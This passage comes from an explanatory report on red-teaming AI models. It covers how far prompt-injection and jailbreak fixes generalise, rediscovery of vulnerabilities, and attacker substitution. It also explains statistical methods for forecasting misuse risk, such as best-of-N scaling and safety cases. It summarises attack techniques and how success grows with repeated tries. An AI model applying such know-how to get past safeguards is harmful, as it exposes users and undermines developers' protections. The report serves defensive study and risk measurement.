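OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute could publish the same measure for GPT-5.6. The system card reports only that the Institute often developed its jailbreaks within hours. If the time needed rose from three hours in the first round to 30 in the last, the fixes had considerable reach. If it stayed at three hours, they may have had little, but testers also get faster as they learn from earlier rounds, which makes the fixes look less effective than they were.

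### GPT-5.6 and attacks it had not trained on

The most detailed evidence on how far a fix reaches concerns prompt injection. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues then tested whether the resulting resistance extended to attacks and situations they had excluded from training.

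They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often each worked on a defending model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. In each area, such as web search, they set aside one whole collection of tasks. They also excluded from the attack training all agentic coding, in which a model works with files and software tools.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
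| Replayed GPT-Red attacks | Stronger attacks, new collections of tasks, or all of agentic coding | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| New GPT-Red attacks in scenarios like those of the 2025 public competition | The scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from that competition | The attacks and their authors | None succeeded, after people corrected one grading error |

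The fix in the first row had substantial but limited reach. After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 still failed against between 11% and nearly half of those it had not seen. The tests were hard by design, and Wallace and colleagues note that grading errors and ambiguous tasks can keep any model from a perfect score. But the tests were easier in one respect, because the attacks were prewritten and GPT-Red could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

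In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red tried out drafts on GPT-5.6 and revised them, which makes the low success rate more impressive. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates of 3.77% for Sol, the flagship, and 3.32% and 2.94% for the two smaller versions. When the attacker typed its message directly into the chat, only about 0.05% of attacks on Sol succeeded.

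These are rates per attempt, and an attacker can make many attempts. If each had an independent 3.77% chance of success, 18 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others. In the public competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. OpenAI has not published the number of scenarios in which GPT-5.6 was broken. OpenAI's tests left out the extra protections used in real products, so the rates for those products should be lower.

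A more basic problem is that GPT-Red supplied the training attacks and also carried out the test, though in scenarios that were new to GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 may have become good at recognising GPT-Red's attacks in particular, in which case a different attacker would succeed more often. This is plausible because GPT-Red uses some methods repeatedly. One is to imitate the target's own reasoning, and on a set of direct attacks of this kind, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

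The human attacks are a partial answer, since GPT-Red did not write them and GPT-5.6 resisted them all. But people wrote them in 2025 to beat older models, and the attacks on Qwen showed that attacks collected from a weaker model can make a stronger one look almost perfect. New attempts by people who could see GPT-5.6's responses, or by an attacker model trained at another company, would be a much better test.

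The benefits don't seem to have extended to jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests of the model without its surrounding safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. This suggests that a developer should not expect a fix for one kind of attack to work on the other. However, OpenAI calls these results directional, and GPT-Red has had less practice with jailbreaks, so the training might still help against them.

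### Grok's improvement in biology

FAR.AI's tests of two versions of Grok suggest that a model's safety can improve in one subject without improving in others. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but no other domain improved. With random search, Timm and colleagues found more universal jailbreaks overall on the newer model.

The attacks were the same in every domain, so if SpaceXAI had made the model generally better at recognising disguised requests, the number should have fallen in chemistry and explosives too. A biology classifier, or extra training on biology questions, would better explain the results. But FAR.AI compared two releases, not one model before and after a known fix, so the cause is uncertain.

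The fall from ten to zero may also exaggerate the improvement. An attack that worked on 55 of the 72 biology requests with the old model and 52 with the new one would no longer be counted, because it would fall below the threshold of 54, even though it would work almost as well as before.

The automated judge adds to the uncertainty because it missed about a third of real jailbreaks in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would be expected to score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. Ten attacks passed on Grok 4.3, so the judge evidently missed a smaller share for some attacks. The improvement is probably real because the same judge scored both models, but the count of zero universal jailbreaks doesn't show that Grok 4.5 is hard to jailbreak in biology.

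### Old failures in new models

A fix that works today may stop working in the next release. The developer may train the new model from a different starting point, or loosen a safeguard that annoyed users. Some safeguards also have to be rebuilt for each model. For example, OpenAI trains separate classifiers to read each model's internal activity, because the patterns of activity differ between models. If 5% of old fixes stopped working at each release, about 40% would have failed at least once after ten releases.

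OpenAI retests some known attacks. Its system card gives the share of known prompt injections that successive models resisted in two test sets. The first set targets connectors, which link the model to services such as email. The second contains stronger attacks on web search and function calling, which lets the model operate other software.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
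| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

Neither column shows a decline, but an average can rise while some old failures return. If the second set contained 1,000 attacks, GPT-5.4 resisted 697 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 910. The 90 that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol could all be attacks that GPT-5.4 had resisted, and the total would not show it. Readers could check this only if OpenAI published results for each attack, or at least the number that had started working again.

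Other results got worse. OpenAI noted a slight safety regression from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 on the biology tests described above. It also had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last answer in each of a sample of real ChatGPT conversations. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, while bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Either change could be noise, because OpenAI compared many categories and used a significance threshold that about one comparison in ten would pass by chance. Testing on real conversations is useful for finding failures that ordinary users run into, but it would rarely expose one that takes a deliberate attack.

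Some outsiders also retest models. 0DIN tried its stock of known jailbreaks on three successive Claude models, and FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release. Neither keeps a public record of when developers fixed each failure and whether it came back. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to publish, for every model, how frequent and severe jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix, which would fill part of this gap.

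Such a record would need to store more than the original prompts, because a developer that has filtered their exact wording will pass a retest even if the underlying weakness has returned. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each jailbreak into a reusable template, so that testers can generate new versions for every release. Retesting with these versions would also measure how well the original fix works on prompts the developer has never seen.

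## Whether attackers find the same failures as testers

Fixing a failure prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have exploited it and doesn't succeed another way. Suppose a developer fixes 100 failures, 20 of which attackers would have exploited. If attackers succeed by switching to a different failure in 15 of those 20 cases, only five of the 100 fixes prevent harm.

Security researchers call it rediscovery when someone independently finds a flaw that another person has already found. The risk depends on whether one of them is an attacker and on who finds the flaw first. According to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, the value of a report depends partly on how likely attackers were to exploit the flaw before another well-meaning researcher reported it. The available measurements of rediscovery come from conventional software.

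### Rescorla's case against hunting for vulnerabilities

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding and publishing vulnerabilities does any good. He presented the argument at a workshop in 2004 and published a journal version in 2005.

It starts with a researcher who has found a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, which also tells attackers about the flaw. Many users take months to install fixes, so attackers can exploit the flaw against them in the meantime. Call the cost of these attacks C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no cost unless someone else finds the flaw. An attacker who finds it will exploit it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until the vendor learns of it and publishes a fix. The public attacks then follow as before. If p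 is the probability of rediscovery by an attacker, reporting the flaw reduces the expected harm only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

p has to exceed 50% if the secret attacks do as much damage as the public ones, and 91% if they do a tenth as much. Rescorla expected the secret attacks to do less damage, because few attackers know about the flaw and heavy use would reveal it.

Rescorla also thought that p was low. If a program has many flaws and people find them in random order, two people are unlikely to find the same one. In that case, p can't exceed the share of all flaws that anyone ever finds. To estimate this share, he analysed 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database and found only weak evidence that programs were running out of flaws. On his most favourable estimate, people took about 2.5 years to find half of a program's flaws, but the data were also compatible with no depletion.

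Rescorla argued that even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, it is better to suffer the damage later. He discounted future costs by 3% to 12% a year, so the expected cost of waiting was 89% to 66% of the cost of an attacker finding the flaw today. Reporting a flaw would then be worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker cost at least 12% to 52% more than discovery by a researcher.

Where he could, Rescorla chose assumptions that favoured reporting, such as that everyone who rediscovers a vulnerability is an attacker. But he said his data were in bad shape, and he did not claim to have proved that finding vulnerabilities is useless. He recommended moving some of the effort spent on finding them into faster patching and recovery.

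### Ozment's reply

Critics immediately objected to the assumption that bugs are discovered at random. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, one wrote that the bugs he found were strongly correlated with those others found. Rescorla (2004) replied that how often this happens was an open question that needed more study.

Andy Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked for cases of independent rediscovery in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of the 182 vulnerabilities for which Microsoft credited a finder, 14 (7.7%) had two or three people report them independently before the patch came out. Ozment checked this in the finders' published reports or by writing to them. The true rate was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone and usually patched a flaw in less than three months,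 which left little time for others to find it.

Ozment also explained why discovery isn't random. People use similar tools and concentrate on the same security-critical parts of a program. When somebody finds a new type of flaw or a new kind of target, others look for more of the same. In 2004, for example, researchers turned to graphics libraries and published 22 vulnerabilities in them within three months.

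This refutes the claim that rediscovery is negligible, but it does not overturn Rescorla's conclusion. With p at 7.7%, his inequality holds only if secret attacks do at least 12 times as much damage as public ones. The case for reporting is stronger if p is much higher over the software's whole life than in the few months before a patch.

### Whether old code runs out of vulnerabilities

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested Rescorla's other claim with better data. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported in the operating system OpenBSD over 7.5 years and used the project's records to establish when each entered the code. Of these, 87 were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

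So the number of unreported flaws was falling, though slowly. Half of the old flaws that people reported had gone unreported for at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and the only one that fitted the data acceptably implied that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end of the study period. By Rescorla's own formula, the chance of rediscovery over such a period could then be as high as about two thirds.

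However, Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people were looking, so some of the decline may reflect people losing interest in old code. They had also chosen OpenBSD because its developers were unusually concerned with security. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable over time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

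Developers have much less time to find and fix all the failures in an AI model before they release the next version. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 is dated 12 weeks after the release of Fable 5. Retraining can also add new failures as well as remove old ones.

### Two measurements from 2017

Interest in rediscovery grew because governments keep some vulnerabilities secret for spying and police work. If others are likely to find the same flaws, keeping them secret leaves the public exposed.

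Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by the research organisation RAND, examined 207 vulnerabilities from a private group that finds flaws and writes programs to exploit them. The researchers divided 2002 to 2016 into equal intervals. At the end of each, they counted how many of the flaws the group held had become public, removed those, and carried the rest forward. With one-year intervals, the median share that became public was 5.7%. Over all 14 years, 40% became public.

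Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead counted duplicate reports of 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a rediscovery only if two different parties had reported the flaw, though one could be Google's own automated testing system. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android.

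The gap between the studies is widest over short periods:

| Period | RAND's private collection | Chrome | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | No figure | 6.9% | 13.9% |
| Three months | 0.87% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| One year | 5.7% | 10.2% | 21.9% |

### Why the estimates differ

The two studies looked at different flaws. The private group wanted flaws it could exploit, and RAND's researchers thought the group's collection resembled what a sophisticated state might hold. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to vendors, which probably included more easily found ones.

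Differences in difficulty alone can produce a gap this large. In the earlier example of a system with 20 easy failures and 80 hard ones, suppose a second team searches for ten days. It would have an 89% chance of finding each easy failure and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. A study of the first team's easy findings would therefore measure a rediscovery rate about 18 times as high as a study of its hard ones.

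Rediscovery rates may also depend on severity. In data that the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues, the rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws, but 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two levels. If rediscovery is rarer for the worst flaws, an average over all findings overstates how often a fix prevents the most serious harm.

The studies also observed different events. RAND recorded when a privately held flaw became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that this doesn't quite match what critics of government secrecy most want to know. The figures would miss an adversary who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Ablon acknowledged that comparing several private collections would have been ideal.

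Herr and colleagues could observe a rediscovery only while people still had a reason to report it, usually until the patch came out. This is at least part of the reason the Chrome and Android rates level off after three months. Records also miss some rediscoveries. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Other errors make the rate too high. Some people submit the same bug under several names to collect more rewards, and the first version of the study mistook automatically generated duplicates for rediscoveries.

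RAND's use of medians probably lowers its short-term rates. At 0.87% per 90 days, about 3.5% of flaws would become public in a year, but RAND found 5.7% when it used yearly intervals. If disclosures come in bursts, most short intervals contain few or none, and the few intervals with many disclosures have little effect on the median.

A rate of roughly 5% to 20% a year is a reasonable summary for serious software flaws, and the low end applies to flaws that skilled private groups hold. None of these studies directly measured how often attackers find what testers have found.

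### What carries over to AI models

The disclosure half of Rescorla's argument mostly fails for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can change a classifier for everyone at once without announcing what was wrong. C_pub is close to zero, so almost any chance of rediscovery makes the fix worthwhile, leaving aside the effort of finding the failure and the harmless requests that the fix blocks. Rescorla noted that the calculation changes if vendors can fix flaws without disclosing them. But his argument applies fully to open-weight models, because a developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A published jailbreak may go on working for as long as anyone uses those copies.

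The probability of rediscovery for AI failures is unknown. No AI developer appears to have published how often people independently report the same jailbreak, and no published study appears to compare the jailbreaks attackers use with those a red team had already found. In software bounties, 30 to 40% of submissions are duplicates, but that figure can't be used as a rediscovery rate, which is the share of flaws reported more than once. If 35 of 100 submissions are duplicates, the other 65 describe different flaws. The rediscovery rate would be 54% if 35 of those flaws had one duplicate each, but only 1.5% if a single obvious flaw accounted for all 35 duplicates.

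For jailbreaks, the answer also depends heavily on what counts as the same failure. If FAR.AI repeated its random search on Grok 4.5, it would have less than one chance in 1,000 of hitting any of the 63 universal jailbreaks it found the first time. But each of those jailbreaks uses one of only 23 core strategies, so the two searches would probably share many strategies. Two jailbreaks should count as the same failure if the fix for one also blocks the other. Attackers will almost never use the exact variant a tester reported, but rediscovery could be common if the fix blocks the whole strategy.

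Attackers and testers probably find many of the same strategies. They draw on the same papers and forums, and attacks that beat a well-defended model such as Claude Opus 4.5 often work on other models too. Different attackers can also come up with the same new idea, as GPT-Red and outside researchers did.

Overlap with testers' findings should be much lower for skilled attackers, who can invent methods and have strong reasons to keep them private. They are also the most likely to get past a well-defended model, so the failures that matter most in such a model may be the ones testers are least likely to find. This resembles the contrast between RAND's private collection and the bugs people report to vendors.

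0DIN says that 11 of the jailbreaks in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 at launch. This is only indirect evidence about whether attackers find the same failures as testers. 0DIN made the count itself and, as a vendor, has an interest in showing that its catalogue is valuable. If the count is right, someone with a similar collection could have broken some of Fable 5's safeguards on the first day without searching for anything new. But 0DIN did not show that any attacker had such a collection, or that one of the 11 was the technique Amazon's researchers had found.

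Developers of hosted models could measure rediscovery more directly than software vendors can. When a tester reports a jailbreak, the developer could search whatever conversation logs it keeps for earlier uses of the same method by other people. The share of reports with a match would be a lower bound on rediscovery, because the search would miss disguised variants.

### Substitution within one model

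An attacker who is blocked on one failure can look for another. Suppose a model has ten equally harmful failures, and an attacker finds each at an average rate of once per 100 hours. An attacker who tries for 20 hours has an 86% chance of finding at least one. Fixing five of the ten reduces this only to 63%, and fixing nine reduces it to 18%. For an attacker who gives up after an hour, fixing five cuts the chance nearly in half, from 9.5% to 4.9%.

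Fixes therefore reduce casual misuse roughly in proportion to the share of failures they remove, but they do little against a determined attacker until few failures are left. A fix that stops many related attacks helps more because it also blocks attacks the attacker could switch to.

### Substitution between models

A blocked attacker can also switch to another company's model, and some models are much easier to jailbreak than others. Suppose 100 people would have misused a model, and a fix stops all of them. If 70 switch to an equally capable model with weak safeguards and succeed there, total harm falls by only 30%, although the first developer sees misuse of its own model fall to zero. If the other model helps them do only half as much harm, total harm falls by 65%.

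How much a fix reduces harm therefore depends on what the next-best model can do. Blocking the technique that Amazon's researchers had used on Fable 5 probably prevented little harm of that kind, because other models could find the same vulnerabilities. But when only the most capable model has an ability, attackers who need it have no alternative, so safeguards on that model can reduce total harm by almost as much as they reduce harm through that model. The reduction in total harm shrinks as other models gain the same ability.

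In prompt injection, the victim chooses the model, not the attacker. A thief who wants one company's files has to attack whichever agent that company uses, so fixing that agent protects the company even if every other agent is vulnerable. A thief who will take anyone's credit card details can move on to people with weaker agents. In that case, the fix protects the developer's own customers, but some of the harm shifts to other people.

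## Turning discovery rates into an estimate of deployed risk

A developer who has estimates of the share found, the fix rate and substitution can multiply them to get a rough figure for the harm that remains:

remaining share of risk = 1 − d × f × g × (1 − s)

Here d is the risk-weighted share of exploitable failures that testers find, f is the fix rate, g is the effectiveness of the fixes, and s is the share of the averted harm that returns through substitution. The formula is an illustration, not an established model.

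Suppose testers find failures that account for 80% of the risk, the developer deploys fixes for 70% of that share, and the fixes are 90% effective. The fixes then prevent 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 50.4% of the original harm, so about 50% remains if no blocked attacker succeeds another way. If blocked attackers still cause half of the prevented harm by other means, about 75% remains.

### Which input matters most

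Halving any of d, f, g or 1 − s halves the harm averted, but some inputs could plausibly vary more than others. In the table below, one input changes at a time while the others stay at d = 0.8, f = 0.7, g = 0.9 and s = 0.5.

| Input | Worse value | Risk remaining | Better value | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted share found (d) | 0.4 | 87.4% | 1 | 68.5% |
| Fix rate (f) | 0.4 | 85.6% | 1 | 64.0% |
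| Effectiveness of fixes (g) | 0.5 | 86.0% | 1 | 72.0% |
| Substitution (s) | 0.9 | 95.0% | 0 | 49.6% |

The worse value for f is close to the latest fix rate Cobalt reported for language-model applications, and the worse value for g is close to GPT-5.6's weakest result on replayed attacks. The worse values for d and s are guesses. Over these ranges, substitution (s) affects the estimate most and has the least data behind it. If s is 0.5, half the harm would remain even if a developer found every failure and fixed it perfectly.

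The right value of s depends on whose risk the developer wants to estimate. A company estimating only its own exposure would leave out attackers who switch to another company's model.

Of the other three inputs, raising the fix rate to 100% reduces deployed risk the most, because that rate is the furthest from 100%. A developer in this position would gain more from fixing the failures it already knows about than from paying for more testing.

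The Good–Turing method can estimate d. If the chance that the next report describes a new failure is 20%, d is about 0.8. This assumes that testers run into each failure as often as users or attackers do, and that all failures are equally harmful.

### What the formula leaves out

The multiplication is exact only if each input is measured on the risk carried forward from the previous step. For example, the fix rate must be the share of the found risk that the developer fixes. Published fix rates give the share of findings fixed, which can differ widely from the share of risk.

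Suppose testers report ten failures. Nine carry one unit of risk each and the tenth carries 11, for a total of 20. A developer who fixes seven of the ten has a fix rate of 70% by count. If the large one is among the three left open, the fixed failures carry only 35% of the risk. If the three left open are all small, the fixed failures carry 85%. With d = 0.8, g = 0.9 and no substitution, the remaining share of risk is 75% in the first case and 39% in the second, while the count-based fix rate gives 50% in both. Cobalt's research director suspects that teams do the easy fixes first. If the hard problems are also the dangerous ones, those teams could end up nearer 75%.

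The formula also leaves out the effect of fixes on failures nobody reported, which makes it too pessimistic. If fixes remove half of the risk from those failures, the remaining share of risk in the original example falls from 50% to 40%. New failures introduced by the fixes increase the remaining share. If retraining adds failures that carry 10% of the original risk, the share rises from 50% to 60%.

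The formula also assumes that the amount of use stays constant. If three times as many people use the model after release, in the same ways, and the remaining share is 50%, the total harm is 1.5 times the original.

### From a share to a number of failures

To get from a share to an amount, a developer needs to know how heavily people will use the system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the simplest conversion:

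expected failures = number of queries × chance that a query fails

At 10 million queries a day and a failure chance of one in 100,000 per query, the developer should expect 100 failures a day. The paper presents this as a first-order approximation that assumes independent queries under fixed conditions. The expected number is still right if failures cluster, as long as the failure chance is the average over real traffic. Red-team prompts are a poor source for that average because testers choose them to cause failures.

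The estimate also depends on how a failure is defined. The paper compares a strict definition that counts only harmful answers, a wider one that adds anything other than a refusal, and a third that also adds gibberish. If harmful answers are a small part of the total under the widest definition, multiplying that rate by the number of queries would mostly count malfunctions.

### Repeated attempts on the same request

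Attackers can also try the same request many times. The earlier formula for the chance of at least one success in N tries, 1 − (1 − p)^N, works for a single prompt with success chance p, but using the average p across a set of prompts can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose testers try 100 harmful requests on a model, and the average chance of success is 1% per try. If every request has exactly that chance, practically all of them will succeed at least once in 1,000 tries each. If ten requests have a 10% chance and the other 90 have none, the average is still 1%, but only ten will ever succeed. A test with one try per request can't distinguish these cases, because it would find one success on average in both.

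Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by letting the chance vary between requests. Their method, SABER, assumes that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The density at success chance θ is proportional to

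θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

A request with success chance θ resists N tries with probability (1 − θ)^N. Multiplying the density by this probability only raises the second exponent by N, so the average over all requests has an exact form:

share of requests that resist N tries = Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When N is large, Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α), which leaves

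share of requests that resist N tries ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

This pattern arises because a request that survives N tries probably has a success chance θ below about 1/N. Near zero, the Beta density is proportional to θ^(α−1), so the share of requests below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α). The hardest requests to break therefore determine how the attack success rate (ASR) grows.

A tester who has already made n tries per request can remove C by starting from the measured result:

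share resisting N tries ≈ share resisting n tries × (n/N)^α

If 25% of requests still resist after 100 tries and α is 0.37, about 11% should still resist after 1,000. Feng and colleagues' fitted values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. After ten times as many tries, 71% of the requests that had resisted would still resist at the lowest α, and 4% at the highest.

### How accurate SABER is

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates. They then applied SABER to only 100 of these attempts to predict the ASR after 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points.

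The usual method had an average error of 12.04 points. It puts each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^N. If a request never succeeded in 100 tries, p is 0, so its estimated chance of success stays at zero however long the attacker continues. The method did not overestimate the true rate in any of the 12 combinations, and it usually underestimated it by a wide margin.

The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly scrambles letters and capitals did worse on the first try than a model trained to write jailbreak suffixes. The random attack overtook the trained model at 15 tries, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

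Testers can run the method in reverse to estimate how many tries an attacker needs to break 95% of requests. In three cases, Feng and colleagues used 200 tries per request to predict that an attacker would need 466, 382 and 197 tries, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Such estimates are useful to a developer that bans accounts after a set number of suspicious requests.

SABER's accuracy is impressive for a tenfold extrapolation, but a much longer one would depend more on the Beta assumption. The Beta distribution fit acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations, and the largest error, six points, occurred in one of the other three. The distribution also assumes that every request can succeed, so the predicted ASR approaches 100% as tries increase. If a classifier blocks some requests every time, the prediction will eventually be too high.

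A judge's false alarms also accumulate over repeated tries. Feng and colleagues counted the judge as part of the process they were predicting, so they showed that SABER predicts how many requests the judge will mark as answered, which may differ from how many an attacker could actually get answered.

### Forecasting the worst queries at deployment

Most of the risk in deployment may come from a few unusually effective prompts that a small test is unlikely to include. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test with far fewer prompts than deployment to try to predict how effective the worst deployment prompts will be.

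One way to estimate deployed risk starts with each prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses has some such chance, so a test in which nothing went wrong still provides data. The estimate uses only the ten highest probabilities in the test. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods, suggests that these should rise predictably as the number of prompts grows, with −log p for the worst prompt following a power law in the number of prompts.

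As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has p = e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, and the worst of 1,000 has p = e^(−5), or 0.7%. The exponent halved when the number of prompts grew tenfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have p = e^(−2.5), or 8%, and the worst of 100,000 will have p = e^(−1.25), or 29%. A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts and seen nothing worse than 0.7% would have reason to worry about a release that will receive 100,000 prompts.

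Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts asking for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote the prompts. In most tests, they measured the probability that the model would output one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly without generating any answers.

| Forecast | Typical error | Typical error of a simpler method |
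|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test prompts | 20-fold | 320-fold |

These errors are converted from the log-scale averages that Jones and colleagues report. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the results instead of concentrating on the highest. The 50-fold error reflects some very large misses on tiny probabilities, but the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, and in 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

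The researchers also ran a smaller test closer to real misuse, sampling full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a key ingredient or term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

The forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, whereas a popular model answers billions of queries. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source. They did not study attackers who change their prompts in response to the model, and note that such attackers could make the forecast inaccurate. The method is therefore better for estimating how often a known style of attack will succeed at scale than for predicting the effects of a new style.

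### From an attacker's effort to expected harm

The risk from determined attackers has to be calculated differently, because they will keep looking for a way through. It depends on how long the safeguards delay them and how many give up before finding one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses red-team results to estimate both.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its plans, distinguishes cases based on a model's inability to do serious harm from those based on safeguards. Clymer and colleagues' example is based on safeguards. It concerns novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who try to cause large-scale harm with a model that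 could help them.

Experts first write a set of requests that represent what such a person would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers, and the developer tracks how many requests each red-teamer has gotten answered over time. Account bans would interrupt this work, so the developer doesn't enforce them during the test. Instead, it tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to get a new one, as measured by a separate team, to their total.

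The harm expected in a year is then

attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The chance of success depends on how long each attacker persists. Safeguards reduce it by using up time. If an attacker needs r answers, can use Q of them per week, and spends E(r) weeks getting past the safeguards, then

chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) weeks = chance without safeguards after r/Q weeks

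The developer finally subtracts the harm that would have happened without any AI model, which leaves the harm the model adds.

### A worked example with invented inputs

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain attack, and each success does $10 million of damage. Sixty give up after four weeks, 30 after 12 and ten after 36. Each attacker can use five of the model's answers a week. The red team found that getting each answer past the safeguards takes an extra 0.4 weeks, so progress that would take one week with an unguarded model takes three. An attacker who persists for 12 weeks therefore gets as far as one who had an unguarded model for four weeks.

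| People | Weeks before giving up | Chance of success without AI | With an unguarded model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 30 | 12 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 36 | 3% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.45 | 4.1 | 0.8 |

The unguarded model adds 4.1 − 0.45 = 3.65 successes a year, or $36.5 million in damage. With safeguards it adds 0.35 successes, or $3.5 million, so the safeguards remove about 90% of the added harm. The ten most patient people account for more than half of the added harm that remains. Such estimates therefore depend heavily on how many people like this there are, which no red team can measure.

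The result also depends on whether each answer takes attackers separate effort. Suppose the red team instead finds a universal jailbreak after eight weeks, and every later answer takes no extra effort. Someone with 12 weeks still gets only four weeks of useful work and a 1% chance of success. But someone with 36 weeks gets 28 weeks of useful work and a 15% chance, assuming success rises steadily between the values in the table. The model then adds 1.35 successes a year, almost four times as many. Testers who stop at their first few answers would miss this difference.

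If someone publishes the jailbreak, nobody else has to spend the eight weeks, and the added harm moves towards the $36.5 million a year estimated without safeguards.

### Whether the premises hold

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can choose conservative versions. For example, the calculation assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. More people might try if the model is capable, so a cautious developer would use a higher number.

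The calculation also assumes that safeguards hinder attackers only by slowing them down. Some people may give up because they fear being reported to the police. If so, the estimate would be too high.

The most important premise is that red-teamers break the safeguards at least as fast as attackers would. Clymer and colleagues try to ensure this by hiring skilled people, paying them for success and giving them every resource a novice could obtain, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. This may work for novices acting alone, but it doesn't cover expert groups, and even novices benefit when an expert publishes a method the red team didn't have. New methods such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking can appear between rounds of testing.

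The proposed remedy is to keep testing after release and respond before the estimated risk crosses a limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden release of a universal jailbreak. The risk took three months to pass the limit because the attacks they studied take months to prepare. A developer who responded within one month would therefore be in time. The three-month figure depends on the simulation's inputs, and the argument fails for harms that take only a few answers or a few days, which they leave as an open problem.

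They also call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally more helpful than having no model.

### Checking forecasts against what happens after release

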